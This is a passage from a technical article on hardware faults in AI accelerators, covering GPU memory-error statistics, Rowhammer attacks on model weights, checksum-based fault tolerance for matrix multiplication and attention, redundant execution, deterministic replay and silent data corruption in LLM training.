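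| Row remapping, recorded or failed (63, 64) | 34 | 24 | No jobs affected | 5 of 5 |
| Contained memory error (94) | 13 | 14 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Double-bit memory error (48) | 1 | 17 | No jobs affected | 5 of 5 |

The memory management unit translates a program's addresses into physical ones. Its errors account for 60% of the A100 total and 95% of the H100 total, but they reveal little about the hardware, because a job that fails from its own bug produces the same message if it tries to use an invalid address. Without this category, the table attributes at most 134 failures among 1.4 million jobs to GPU errors.

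The remaining error types, except NVLink errors, ended nearly every job they affected. NVLink errors ended just over half, perhaps because many jobs were not using the link at the time. All ten jobs that had a contained memory error failed, as expected, because containment works by ending the application.

The paper's statement that recovery mechanisms "mitigated" 92% of uncorrectable memory errors on the H100s (22 of 24) therefore means that the GPU stayed usable, not that the job survived. Even so, the figure looks too high, because the same logs contain 19 uncontained memory errors on the H100s, more than the 14 contained ones.

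An H100 averaged 88,768 hours between uncorrectable memory errors and an A100 averaged 283,271, so the H100's error rate was 3.2 times as high. Most of the gap comes from the H100's larger memory, 96 GB instead of 40 GB. Per gigabyte, the H100's rate was about a third higher, but that difference could be chance because the comparison uses only 24 errors for one GPU model and 34 for the other. A simple 95% confidence interval for the per-gigabyte ratio runs from about 0.8 to 2.2.

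Cui and colleagues also argue that 512 remappings are too few for the larger memory, and cite eight remapping failures on the H100s as evidence that spare rows ran out. This is doubtful because the 608 H100s recorded only 16 successful remappings during the study, so few banks could have used up their eight spares unless most were gone before it began. NVIDIA's *User Visible Statistics* defines the failure message, Xid 64, as a failure to record a remapping in the GPU's permanent memory, which doesn't necessarily mean that the spares are gone.

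Outside memory, the H100s did much better than the A100s. Servers with H100s averaged 177,536 hours between control-processor errors, compared with 590 for servers with A100s. Cui and colleagues credit improved drivers and closer integration with the CPU. The H100s on Delta are part of NVIDIA's GH200, which packages a GPU and a CPU together, so separate H100 cards may not show the same improvement. The absence of NVLink errors on the H100s could also partly reflect a change in what the driver logs.

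The study relies on logs, so its counts exclude silent errors. As a rough comparison, ByteDance's figure is 5.1 × 10^−7 silent incidents per GPU-hour, and Delta's A100s reported uncorrectable memory errors at about 7 times that rate and Delta's H100s at about 22 times. An operator of a large cluster will therefore see reported memory errors much more often than known cases of silent corruption.

### Flipping bits on purpose

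Attackers can also cause memory errors deliberately. DRAM, used for a GPU's main memory, stores each bit as a small electric charge. Repeatedly activating one row of memory cells can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows until bits flip. Rowhammer attacks exploit this effect. They first affected CPU memory, but in 2025 researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated one, GPUHammer, on an NVIDIA workstation GPU.

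The attacker runs a program on the same GPU as the victim's model and tries to flip a high exponent bit in one of the model's weights. In the Toronto experiments, a single flip could reduce an image classifier's accuracy from about 80% to less than 1%.

ECC repairs a single flip in a word, which stops the basic attack. Two flips cause an uncorrectable error, so an attacker might still crash the victim's job but would not silently corrupt its model. Three flips can get past SECDED, which researchers demonstrated on CPU memory in 2019 with considerable effort.

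Data-centre GPUs normally run with ECC on. Some workstation GPUs leave it off by default because they must store the check bits in ordinary memory. On the GPU in the Toronto study, turning ECC on used about 6% of the memory and slowed AI workloads by up to about 10%. That overhead seems reasonable on a GPU that strangers share. Where one trusted user has the whole GPU, the reason to use ECC is to protect against accidental flips.

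### Why these codes do not cover arithmetic

A memory or link code can detect changes to data after its check bits are computed, but not mistakes in the calculation that produced the data. If a faulty multiplier computes 3 × 5 as 14, the memory calculates check bits for 14 and stores a valid code word, so every later read passes the check. This is how Tung and colleagues could find so much silent corruption in a simulated GPU whose memory had ECC.

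Working out the product's check bits from those of the two factors would let the hardware avoid repeating the multiplication, but this is impossible for parity. In binary, 3 (11), 5 (101) and their product, 15 (1111), all have an even number of ones. But 5 × 5 is 25 (11001), which has an odd number. The factors have the same parity bits in both cases, but the products have different ones. Hamming codes have the same problem because they consist of parity bits. A circuit could get the right check bits by repeating the multiplication, but that would roughly double the computation.

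Remainders carry over in multiplication. Both 24 and 31 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, so their product must leave the same remainder as 3 × 3 = 9, which is 2. It does, since 744 = 7 × 106 + 2. Some processors have used remainder checks of this kind for whole-number arithmetic. Neural networks mostly use floating-point numbers, and after each operation the hardware rounds away digits that the remainder depends on. A practical check on their arithmetic has to allow for rounding and take much less computation than a second multiplication.

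## Checksums that verify matrix multiplication

Huang and Abraham (1984), in *Algorithm-Based Fault Tolerance for Matrix Operations*, described a way to check a matrix product with little extra computation. The method, called algorithm-based fault tolerance (ABFT), compares sums that must agree if the product is right. In principle, it could check most of the arithmetic in a large language model.

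### Row sums and column sums

Let C = AB, and let 1 stand for a column of ones. Multiplying a matrix by this column adds up each of its rows. Because matrix multiplication is associative,

(AB)1 = A(B1).

The left side gives the row sums of the finished product, C. The right side gives the same sums without using C, by summing each row of B and multiplying A by the resulting column. Similarly, summing each column of A and multiplying the resulting row by B must give the column sums of C.

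The product of A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]] is C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]. The rows of B add up to 11 and 15, so the rows of C should add up to 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93, and they do. The columns of A add up to 4 and 6, so the columns of C should add up to 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62 and 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72, which they also do.

Suppose a faulty multiplier turns 43 into 47. Row 2 then adds up to 97 instead of 93, and column 1 adds up to 66 instead of 62. Both sums are 4 too high, so subtracting 4 from the one entry they share corrects the error.

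Later versions can also find the column using row sums alone, by adding a second checksum that multiplies the entries of each row by 1, 2, 3 and so on before summing them. For row 2 the correct weighted sum is 1 × 43 + 2 × 50 = 143, and the wrong entry raises it to 147. The weighted and plain sums are both off by 4, and dividing the first error by the second gives the column number, 1. If 50 had become 54 instead, the weighted sum would be off by 8 and the result would be 2.

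### Errors that cancel

The check misses errors that leave every sum unchanged. Raising 19 and 50 by 4 and lowering 22 and 43 by 4 gives [[23, 18], [39, 54]]. All four entries are wrong, but the rows still add up to 41 and 93 and the columns to 62 and 72. Huang and Abraham proved that an error can go undetected only if at least four numbers are wrong, counting the checksums.

Two wrong numbers can make repair impossible. If 19 and 50 are both 4 too high, then both row sums and both column sums are 4 too high, but the same would be true if 22 and 43 were each 4 too high instead. The method is therefore guaranteed to repair one error and detect two, like SECDED in memory.

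A single faulty processor may compute many entries of C, so it could produce errors that cancel. Huang and Abraham showed that to rule this out, an n × n result must be split across at least n² / (2n − 1) processors, or about n/2. A 4,096 × 4,096 result therefore needs 2,049 processors, but a data-centre GPU has only about a hundred cores, so the guarantee doesn't hold there. Detection is still very likely, because the errors would have to cancel in every affected row and column to go unnoticed.

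The check also takes A and B as given, so if an earlier step corrupted A, the product of the corrupted matrix and B will still pass.

### Why a small calculation takes noticeable time

Multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications and nearly as many additions. Computing and comparing all the row and column sums takes about 8n² operations. For n = 4,096, the check adds about 0.1% more operations.

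The measured overhead is usually much higher, because moving data can take longer than calculating with it. *Arithmetic-Intensity-Guided Fault Tolerance for Neural Network Inference on GPUs* (Kosaian and Rashmi, 2021) analysed this problem using arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a program performs per byte it moves to or from memory. The test GPU, NVIDIA's T4, could perform 65 trillion operations per second but move only 320 billion bytes, or one byte for every 203 operations. A program with an arithmetic intensity below 203 leaves the arithmetic units idle while data is moved.

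Adding up a matrix of 16-bit numbers takes half an operation per byte, far below 203. If the check has to read C back from memory, the reading alone takes 203/n as long as the whole multiplication at these peak speeds. For n = 4,096 that is 5%, although the additions are only about 0.01% of the arithmetic.

Programmers can avoid most of this by adding up the results while they are still on the chip. A model's weights stay the same between requests, so a system can compute their checksums once and reuse them. A stored checksum will also stop matching if the weights change in memory.

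For layers with low arithmetic intensity, Kosaian and Rashmi had each thread, the smallest unit of work on a GPU, check its own piece of the product with numbers it had already loaded. This repeats a lot of arithmetic, but on units that would otherwise be idle. Their system timed both this method and a whole-matrix check on every layer, then used the faster one for each layer. Compared with using whole-matrix checks on every layer, this cut the overhead from 17% to 4.6% on a small network for searching video, and from 5.3% to 3.5% on Wide-ResNet-50, a large image classifier.

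The T4 and these networks are now old, but LLMs run into the same limit. When a model generates text for a single user, it multiplies its weights by one vector at a time, which takes about one operation per byte.

Kosaian and Rashmi assume that something else protects the GPU's control logic. This is a large assumption because control faults did the most damage in simulations by Tung and colleagues. A control fault that stops the calculation of both a product and its checksum could leave zeros in both places, and the check would then pass.

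### Telling a fault from rounding

The example above uses small whole numbers, which computers add and multiply exactly. With floating-point numbers, rounding can make the two sums differ even on a chip with no faults. Suppose a row of C should contain 100.3 three times. Near 100, bfloat16 can only store multiples of 0.5, so the chip stores 100.5 each time, and the row adds up to 301.5. The expected sum is 300.9, but near 300 bfloat16 can only store multiples of 2, so the checksum is stored as 300, which is 1.5 less than the row's sum.

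A check therefore reports an error only when the gap exceeds a threshold. A threshold that is too low causes false alarms on healthy chips, while one that is too high misses real errors. Huang and Abraham recommended a small tolerance but said that preventing false alarms was "beyond the scope" of their paper. The problem grows with the size of the matrix. Rexford and Jha (1992), in *Algorithm-based fault tolerance for floating-point operations in massively parallel systems*, found that existing checksums didn't scale well to large floating-point calculations, and proposed splitting the matrices into parts, each with its own checksums.

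A threshold that allows for the worst possible rounding avoids false alarms, but it is too high to be much use. It is set as if every rounding error pushed the sum in the same direction, when in practice most of them cancel. *V-ABFT* (Gao, Hua and Chen, 2026) reports that worst-case thresholds are 10,000 to 100,000 times as large as the actual gaps. A-ABFT, a probabilistic method from 2014, reduces this to between 160 and 4,200 times.

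V-ABFT gets lower thresholds by estimating the gap between the two sums directly from the spread of the numbers in A and B. For one row of A, and a matrix B with N columns, the threshold is

T = e × [ N|μ| Σ|μₖ| + c√(Nμ² Σσₖ² + N²σ² Σμₖ²) + c√N σ √(Σσₖ²) ].

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the row of A, μₖ and σₖ are those of row k of B, and the sums run over all rows of B. The factor e is the relative rounding error, which engineers measure once for each type of chip and number format. It is 0.008 for bfloat16. The constant c is 2.5, which would cover about 99% of cases if the fluctuations followed a bell curve.

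The first term in the brackets covers the part of the gap that comes from the averages. Errors there can build up in one direction, so this term grows in proportion to N. The last term comes from fluctuations around the averages, which partly cancel, so it grows only with √N. The middle term covers combinations of the two.

Computing every standard deviation exactly would take extra time, so V-ABFT uses an upper limit instead:

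σ² ≤ (largest value − μ)(μ − smallest value).

Calculating this upper limit on the variance requires only the largest value, the smallest value and the mean, which a program can collect in one pass. The limit is usually well above the true variance, which raises the threshold and makes false alarms less likely.

Gao and colleagues recorded no false alarms in 100,000 trials for each combination of data and number format, and none in 5,379 multiplications from GPT-2, a small language model. The true rate could still be up to about 3 in 100,000 (with 95% confidence), which would be troublesome in a training run with thousands of multiplications per step. It is probably much lower, because the thresholds were 48 to 158 times the actual gap in bfloat16 and 7 to 20 times in formats with more digits. A-ABFT had no false alarms either, so V-ABFT's advantage is detecting smaller errors.

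To measure detection, they flipped single exponent bits in bfloat16 results. The ranges below cover different distributions of the input data.

| Exponent bit flipped | Factor by which the value changes | Detected, 128 × 1,024 matrix times 1,024 × 256 | Detected, two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 2 | 0–20% | Not reported |
| Second | 4 | 36–70% | Not reported |
| Third | 16 | 73–100% | 0–68% |
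| Fourth | 256 | 99.9–100% | 96–100% |
| Fifth | 65,536 | 100% | 100% |

The check also caught every flip of the three highest bits in the smaller product. The detection rates further up the table are low because the thresholds are large. For two 2,048 × 2,048 matrices of random numbers between 0 and 1, the two sums differed by about 56 on a healthy GPU, and V-ABFT set the threshold at 8,860. A typical entry in such a product is about 512, so a single wrong entry would have to be off by more than 17 times its correct value to raise an alarm.

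Tung and colleagues often found entries that had become zero, and V-ABFT would miss this error in a single entry with a value of 512. But a defective GPU tends to corrupt many entries at regular intervals. If every sixteenth entry in a row of 2,048 such entries became zero, the sum would fall by about 65,000, which is well above the threshold. V-ABFT is therefore probably better at detecting these defects than the figures for single flips suggest, though Gao and colleagues didn't test this.

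Accelerators usually add up products in 32-bit precision and round to bfloat16 only at the end. Gao and colleagues estimate that checking before this rounding allows thresholds about 1,000 times finer, and ByteDance's production system also takes its checksums before rounding. In Gao and colleagues' implementation on Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator, the complete check slowed matrix multiplication by 12% on average, with less than 2% coming from computing the thresholds.

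### Attention and its fused steps

Checksums work for linear operations, so systems usually protect nonlinear ones by computing them twice. This is awkward in attention, the part of an LLM that combines information from different positions in a text. Each position has three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The chip multiplies each query by all the keys to get scores. A step called softmax then takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. The chip uses these weights to average the values.

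More than 99% of the work in attention is matrix multiplication, but softmax comes between two of the multiplications. A checksum that sums the scores can't be carried through softmax, because the sum of the scores doesn't determine the sum of their exponentials. Modern software also fuses these steps into one GPU program, or kernel, that never writes the full table of scores to main memory. A check that reads the scores between steps would force the GPU to store them, which takes time and can exhaust its memory when the text is long.

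Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATTNChecker*, checked the multiplications in attention separately and looked only for extreme errors: infinity, NaN and values above roughly 10^10. They chose these based on tests in which they injected errors into four small language models. A NaN in the query, key or value matrix always turned the loss into NaN, after which training could not continue. Very large finite values did so in 1–54% of cases, depending on the model and the matrix.

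Ordinary checksums can detect an infinity but can't repair it, because the plain and weighted sums both become infinite and their ratio is NaN instead of a column number. ATTNChecker searches the affected row or column for the extreme value and replaces it with the expected sum minus the other entries. It can also repair a whole corrupted row using the column checksums, or a whole corrupted column using the row checksums. It can't repair errors that have spread across both rows and columns.

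ATTNChecker repaired every injected error and added 11% to attention time and 7% to training step time. These measurements come from fine-tuning small models on a server with four A100s, and Liang and colleagues only simulated larger models. They injected one error at a time, whereas a defective GPU often corrupts many values at once. They also assume that training recovers from smaller errors, which experiments by Tyagi and colleagues call into question. Since most corrupted values are neither infinite nor NaN, ATTNChecker is better suited to keeping a run from crashing than to finding silent corruption.

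*FT-Transformer* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) puts the checks inside a fused kernel for deployed models. The checksum is a sum of scores, so its exponential should equal the product of the scores' exponentials, and the kernel compares the two. If two scores are 1 and 2, their sum is 3, and e¹ × e² must equal e³. For the total that softmax divides by, the kernel only checks that the value lies within a possible range.

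Dai and colleagues also changed how the kernel adds up each row. A GPU spreads a row across many threads, and collecting all the numbers in one place is slow, so their kernel adds up every eighth number, which the same thread already holds. Each row then has eight checksums instead of one, and the kernel can repair several errors in the same row if they fall under different checksums. In a test with random bit flips, coverage rose from 48% to 92.5%. The improvement may be smaller on defective hardware, because Tung and colleagues often found errors at every eighth or sixteenth position, which would all fall under the same checksum.

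Overhead averaged 13.9% for attention. In whole-model simulations, it was 4.7% for detection and 9.1% for repairing one error in every attention calculation.

The range of good thresholds can be narrow. For their matrix multiplications, a threshold below 0.4 caused false alarms and one above 0.5 missed errors, so they chose 0.48. Their softmax check did worse, detecting 97.2% of errors with a false alarm rate of 5.9%. That rate may be acceptable if an alarm only triggers a quick recalculation, but it is far too high for reporting defective chips, because real errors are so rare that nearly every report would be false.

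*Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (Titopoulos, Alexandridis and Dimitrakopoulos, 2025) proposed a single checksum for the whole of attention. The method appends to each value vector the sum of its entries, and attention then processes this extra number like any other entry. In the output, the extra number must again equal the sum of the others. For example, suppose the value vectors are (1, 2) and (3, 5), with extra numbers 3 and 8, and the attention weights are 0.25 and 0.75. The output is (2.5, 4.25), which adds up to 6.75, and the extra number is 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 8 = 6.75.

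The checksum verifies the averaging of the values but not the calculation of the weights, because the output and the checksum use the same weights. If an error in the scores changes both weights to 0.5, the output becomes (2, 3.5), which adds up to 5.5. The checksum becomes 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 8, which is also 5.5, so the check passes even though the output is wrong.

Titopoulos and colleagues report detecting 97–99% of injected faults. This is hard to reconcile with their published algorithm, because their faults also hit the stored queries, where an error should change the attention weights and escape detection. Another 0.6–2.7% of faults caused false alarms by hitting the checking circuit. In a design for a special-purpose accelerator, the check added about 5% to the chip's area and less than 2% to its energy use. Its overhead as GPU software would need to be measured separately. ByteDance's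 system checks attention with a different rule, which uses sums of gradients.

### Ignoring errors the model can tolerate

Many small errors make no difference to a network's answer, so recalculating after each one wastes time and energy. *ApproxABFT* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2023) raised the check's thresholds well above rounding error so that it ignores minor errors. An optimisation program chose each layer's thresholds to meet a target accuracy at a given error rate. On four image classifiers, this reduced the computing overhead by an average of 68% compared with an exact check.

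Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ReaLM*, developed a statistical version for language models. They wanted to save energy by running a chip at a lower voltage, which causes occasional errors. Their design multiplies 8-bit whole numbers and adds up the products exactly, so any mismatch in the checksums is a real error rather than a result of rounding, and the method only needs to determine whether that error matters.

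Injecting errors into two language models, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-2-7B, showed that some parts of the network are much more sensitive than others. The most sensitive parts come just before a normalisation step, which rescales a whole vector using its mean and standard deviation. One very large error there distorts both statistics and so changes every entry. Other parts tolerated a few large errors or many small ones, but not a moderate number of medium-sized ones.

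ReaLM's rule follows this pattern. It adds up the mismatches in the column sums to get a total deviation D, then computes a cut-off θ from

log₂ θ = b − (a − 1) log₂ D,

where a is greater than 1, so a larger total deviation lowers the cut-off. The circuit counts the mismatches above θ and recalculates the product only if there are more than a set number of them. Xie and colleagues chose a, b and this number by injecting errors and accepting a loss of 0.5 percentage points of accuracy, or a rise of 0.3 in perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text).

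In simulations, the method used up to 36% less energy than earlier methods, though only 2–3% less in the sensitive parts, and the checking circuit added less than 2% to the chip's area and power.

The main objection is that these limits depend on the tests used to set them. Xie and colleagues evaluated the complete method on one text-prediction test for OPT-1.3B and one multiple-choice test for LLaMA-3-8B, and they did not test whether limits chosen for one task work for another. They may not, because some tasks are more sensitive to errors than others. In a multiple-choice test, a small error changes the result only if it reverses the order of the top two answers, but in a long calculation or a computer program, one wrong digit early can make everything after it wrong. An operator of a general-purpose chatbot doesn't know which tasks users will bring, so the limits would have to suit the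 most sensitive one.

Both methods assume random bit flips, and Xie and colleagues exclude permanent faults because they consider such faults fairly easy to detect. But ByteDance's silent errors all came from lasting defects, which can be hard to reproduce. On a chip with such a defect, even a harmless mismatch is useful evidence, because the next error may be harmful. An operator could use the tolerance only to decide whether to recalculate, and still record every mismatch that rounding can't explain.

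## Running a calculation twice

Running a whole calculation twice and comparing the results doubles the work, but it can detect errors in any operation, while checksums suit only linear ones. Checksums must also tolerate small errors because of rounding. With two runs, however, even a one-bit difference indicates an error if a working chip always returns the same bits for the same inputs.

### Votes and common causes

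A mismatch between two copies of a calculation shows that one result is wrong but not which one. With three copies, a system can take a majority vote and continue with the right answer even if one copy fails. Engineers call these arrangements dual and triple modular redundancy.

Suppose each copy gives a wrong result with probability p, independently of the others. The vote fails if at least two copies are wrong. Exactly two are wrong with probability 3p²(1 − p), and all three with probability p³, which adds up to

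3p² − 2p³.

For p = 0.001 this is about 3 × 10^−6, over 300 times lower than for a single copy. The formula slightly overestimates the chance of a wrong result, because two wrong copies may disagree with each other. The vote then has no majority, so the system can detect the error.

The weak point is the assumption of independence. Three copies may share a power supply, a clock signal or a design flaw, and a single problem there can make them all fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If 5% of each copy's failures have a common cause, the vote fails for that reason alone with probability

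0.05 × 0.001 = 5 × 10^−5.

The independent failures add only about 3 × 10^−6, so the common cause accounts for roughly 95% of the total. The vote now fails only 19 times less often than a single copy. Going from three copies to five would cut the independent part to about 10^−8, but the common-cause part would stay at 5 × 10^−5.

### Lockstep in cars and aircraft

The small computers that control a car's brakes and power steering often have two processor cores running in lockstep. Both cores execute the same instructions, and a circuit compares their outputs on every clock cycle. Many designs run the second core a couple of cycles behind the first, so that a dip in the supply voltage reaches them at different points in the program and is less likely to cause the same error in both.

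Two copies are enough if stopping is safe. A steering computer that finds a mismatch can switch off the power assistance, and the driver can still steer. An airliner's flight controls have to keep working, so they need more copies. The Boeing 777 has three primary flight computers, and each contains three different makes of processor, so one design flaw is less likely to affect all of them.

Data-centre accelerators don't duplicate everything in this way, mainly because of cost. A second core adds little to the price of a car, but duplicating every calculation in a training cluster would take twice as many chips or twice as long. With about one defective chip in a thousand, nearly all of the extra work would confirm results that were already right. Training can also stop and restart from a saved copy of the model, so voting on the correct result is less necessary.

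Even a program that has to correct its errors can wait until two runs disagree before running anything a third time. *Silent Data Corruption Protection through Efficient Task Replication* (2026) applies this idea to programs that split into many smaller tasks. Its method runs the program twice and compares only the final results. If they differ, it traces the mismatch back through the tasks and reruns the parts that may be wrong.

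### Using the gaps in a training run

Some training systems already repeat part of their work. The backward pass needs the forward pass's intermediate results, called activations, but storing them all takes a lot of memory. Many systems therefore discard most activations and recompute them during the backward pass, which is called activation checkpointing.

*SpareTrain* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses this recomputation as the second run. The recomputation normally covers every operation in a group except the last, whose output the system has kept. SpareTrain also reruns the last operation and compares the new output with the original. Because each operation feeds the next, an error earlier in the group will usually change this output too. For a group of four operations, this adds one execution, whereas plain duplication would add at least four.

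Activation checkpointing doesn't repeat the gradient calculations, so SpareTrain has to repeat them itself. It waits until the GPU's arithmetic units are idle because data is moving between GPUs. Until then, the GPU must keep the inputs and outputs in memory, which is scarce. Before training, a planner measures the free memory and the length of each idle period, then decides which operations to repeat later. If memory runs short, SpareTrain repeats the shortest operations immediately and leaves longer ones for the idle periods. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text through only some parts of the network, the idle periods vary from step to step, so a second planner makes some of these decisions during training.

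On up to 32 NVIDIA H200 GPUs, SpareTrain reduced throughput by 3–14% compared with unprotected training. Park and colleagues put the overhead of plain duplication at 100%, but duplication reduced throughput by only 18–35% on their own cluster. In their breakdown of a training step for the model Mistral-Large, the GPUs spent only 31.5% of the time calculating and most of the rest communicating. Doubling the calculation therefore makes each step only 31.5% longer, which should reduce throughput by 24%, close to the measured 24–28%. Both methods would reduce throughput more in a job whose GPUs spend more of their time calculating.

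SpareTrain runs every operation twice, and Park and colleagues therefore describe its error detection as complete. Both runs use the same GPU, however, and detection is complete only if they never produce the same wrong result.

Another way to save work is to repeat only the most sensitive calculations. TrainSDC, by Xia and colleagues, repeats only those that produce the queries and keys for attention. Errors injected there hardly changed the loss at first, but they left the model further from a fault-free run than errors in most other parts of the forward pass did. Many of those other errors suddenly changed the size of the signal, which a simpler check can detect. The complete method added 1.65% to training time for one small model and 6.76% for another.

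TrainSDC relies on faults being transient, because it responds to an alarm by repeating the whole step. In their experiments, Xia and colleagues turned off fault injection for the repeat. A defective GPU might make another error during the repeat, so the experiments don't show how well the method would recover on such hardware.

### Google's replays

Google repeats only the training steps that look suspicious. According to *Gemini* (2023), the system that trained the first Gemini models was fully deterministic, meaning the same inputs always gave the same result. Engineers could therefore replay a calculation to find the hardware that had computed it wrongly. On large runs, finding it could still take many hours, and the team then had to redo many steps that might be corrupt.

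*Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a faster way to run a calculation twice. When a step's metrics look suspicious, the system immediately reruns the step and compares checksums of each chip's intermediate results. It usually identifies a chip with intermittent errors within a few minutes and removes it from the job.

Google replayed about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those replays revealed real hardware corruption. That is

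0.0025 × 0.06 = 0.00015,

or one corrupted step in about 6,700. The other 94% of replays were false alarms, but each one cost only a single extra step, so the system could afford a sensitive trigger.

The true rate of corruption was probably higher, because errors that leave the metrics looking normal never trigger a replay. *Gemini 2.5* gives no figure for these errors.

### The same inputs must give the same bits

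These methods depend on healthy hardware giving identical results every time. Accelerators often don't, because rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. In bfloat16, numbers between 256 and 512 must be multiples of 2. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which the chip rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 does the same. But adding the two 1s first gives 2, and 256 + 2 is 258. Accelerators usually add in float32, where the differences are much smaller, but a bit-by-bit comparison still detects them.

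The order of additions can change for several reasons. On one GPU, thousands of threads may add their numbers to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Across a cluster, the software that averages gradients adapts to the state of the network, so a failed network card can change the order. The number of GPUs can also change it. In an experiment in *SDCs in the Wild*, switching between 64 and 128 GPUs changed the loss by more than a faulty GPU did. Without determinism, comparing the loss from two such runs would reveal little about the hardware.

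When a model is answering users, the main reason the same request can produce different outputs is batch size. A server processes requests in batches, which get larger when more people are using it. GPU software splits up a matrix multiplication differently for different batch sizes, which changes the order of additions. One user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people sent requests at the same time. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab identified this cause in 2025. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), an article by the software vendor Morph, cites a test in which 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different outputs. With kernels that keep the same order of additions at every batch size, all 1,000 outputs matched.

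Morph puts the overhead of fully deterministic serving at about 34%. The overhead of deterministic training can be close to zero. ByteDance measured a difference of less than 0.01% in step time, and its engineers spent 70% less time debugging. Training is easier to make deterministic because the batch size is usually fixed, so engineers can choose one fast kernel for each operation. A server has to produce the same bits whether the batch size is one or several hundred, which rules out some of the fastest kernels.

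ByteDance's low figure also reflects considerable engineering. The company fixed the order of communication between GPUs, turned off automatic kernel selection and rewrote several kernels. Random choices, such as the order of the training data, can stay if the system can reproduce them exactly in a replay.

### The same chip or another one

Repeating a calculation on the same chip adds little overhead because the data is already there, but the chip may make the same mistake twice. Suppose a defective chip gets a certain calculation wrong with probability q on each run and always returns the same wrong value. If the first result is wrong, the second will match it with probability q. Comparing the two results therefore misses a fraction q of the chip's errors, or less if the wrong values vary.

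| Fault | q | Errors missed on the same chip | Errors missed on a healthy second chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transient | Close to 0 | Almost none | Almost none |
| Intermittent, wrong in one run in 1,000 | 0.001 | Up to 0.1% | None |
| Intermittent, wrong in every second run | 0.5 | Up to 50% | None |
| Permanent, wrong in every run | 1 | Up to 100% | None |

The middle rows assume the two runs go wrong independently. If a chip makes errors only when it is hot, two runs a millisecond apart may both fail. A longer delay between runs helps, and activation checkpointing provides one automatically because the second run happens in the backward pass.

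Real chips cover almost the whole range of q. When ByteDance replayed the work that had raised an alarm, some defective GPUs produced errors on every replay and others on only one in 100 million. The wrong values can also vary. Lei and colleagues ran one matrix multiplication 920,000 times on a faulty GPU. The correct value was −8.58 × 10^20, but they saw three different wrong results: one near zero, one large with the wrong sign, and infinity. Repeating the calculation on the same GPU would catch nearly all such errors.

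None of the 18 incidents that Lei and colleagues found at ByteDance recurred on every run. This is biased evidence in favour of repeating work on the same chip, because 12 of the 18 came from checks that compare fingerprints of two runs on the same GPU. These checks can't detect an error that repeats exactly, so a GPU with such an error would have been much less likely to enter the sample.

Using a second chip solves this problem but requires communication. For example, a second chip might repeat the multiplication of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in bfloat16. Even if it already holds one of them, the model's weights, it must receive the other, which takes up about 34 megabytes. Sending that matrix takes about 0.67 milliseconds at 50 gigabytes per second, a typical speed for a fast network link. The multiplication itself takes only 0.14 milliseconds on a chip that performs 10^15 operations per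 second. Links inside a server are several times faster, but training already uses them heavily.

A second group of chips can repeat an entire training step from the same data and weights and exchange only fingerprints, which avoids most of this traffic. Those chips do no new training while repeating the step, so ByteDance uses this kind of replay to locate a faulty machine after an alarm rather than as a constant check.

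As a compromise, Google's Ironwood TPU repeats only a sample of the calculations in its vector unit, which has many parallel lanes and handles operations other than matrix multiplication. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes how the chip repeats operations from odd-numbered lanes on even-numbered lanes when those are idle. This doesn't slow the chip down, and it can catch a permanent defect in a single lane because the second run uses different circuits. It would probably miss a fault in something both lanes share, such as the logic that sends them their instructions.

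For most training jobs, it makes sense to repeat work routinely on the same chip and occasionally on a different one. The routine repeats catch transient errors and most intermittent ones with little overhead. Errors that recur every time are the easiest to find with an occasional check, because a single comparison with a healthy chip reveals them if the inputs trigger them.

Even running the calculation on a second chip won't reveal an error if every chip of that model has the same design flaw, or if the kernel has a bug, because both runs will return the same wrong answer. An operator could compare results from different models of chip, as the Boeing 777 does with its processors. But different accelerators often add numbers in different orders, so their results won't match bit for bit, and the comparison would again need a threshold to allow for rounding differences.

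## Watching a training run for signs of corruption

Checksums and repeated runs test individual calculations. A training job also produces a few summary numbers at every step, such as the loss and the size of the gradient, and comparing them with their recent values takes almost no compute. This comparison can only detect corruption that changes those numbers.

### Training on machines known to be faulty

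The most direct evidence comes from *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, for which Amazon researchers obtained 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's stress tests. They trained the same model simultaneously on each faulty server and a healthy one. Healthy servers always produced identical results, bit for bit, so any difference within a pair came from corruption.

In one experiment, the researchers overwrote the faulty server's results with the correct ones after each attention or feed-forward block (the two main parts of a layer), so errors couldn't build up. Three of the 15 servers made no errors in this test. On the worst server, 2.9% of attention's output values in the forward pass were wrong, compared with a few in a billion on several others. Errors tended to come in bursts.

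In another experiment, the researchers let errors build up within a training step and then reset the weights. They measured the gradient's norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values. On the worst server, the norm of the error in the gradient was 5.1% of the correct gradient's norm.

Finally, they trained an eight-billion-parameter model for 2,500 steps without correcting any errors. The loss on every faulty server stayed nearly identical to the healthy server's, but the weights drifted steadily away. They drifted at about the same speed on most servers, although the servers' error rates differed enormously. The researchers conclude that an error only has to push training onto a slightly different path, and that training then widens the gap. Drift is weak evidence of damage, because changing the order of the training data also leads to different weights.

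The researchers also fine-tuned an existing model, Mistral-7B, by training it further on six sets of questions, one at a time. Most of the resulting models were about as accurate as those from the healthy server. Their answers differed from the healthy server's about as often as they did when only the order of the training data changed. But one server produced models that scored zero on two of the six tasks. On one of these tasks, the loss spiked just before the end of training, too late to recover. The loss also spiked on two other servers, but earlier in training, and it recovered.

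The earlier measurements did not predict which server would ruin a model. In the block-by-block test, the server that ruined one got about two attention values in a billion wrong, while the server with 2.9% wrong values produced good models on all six tasks.

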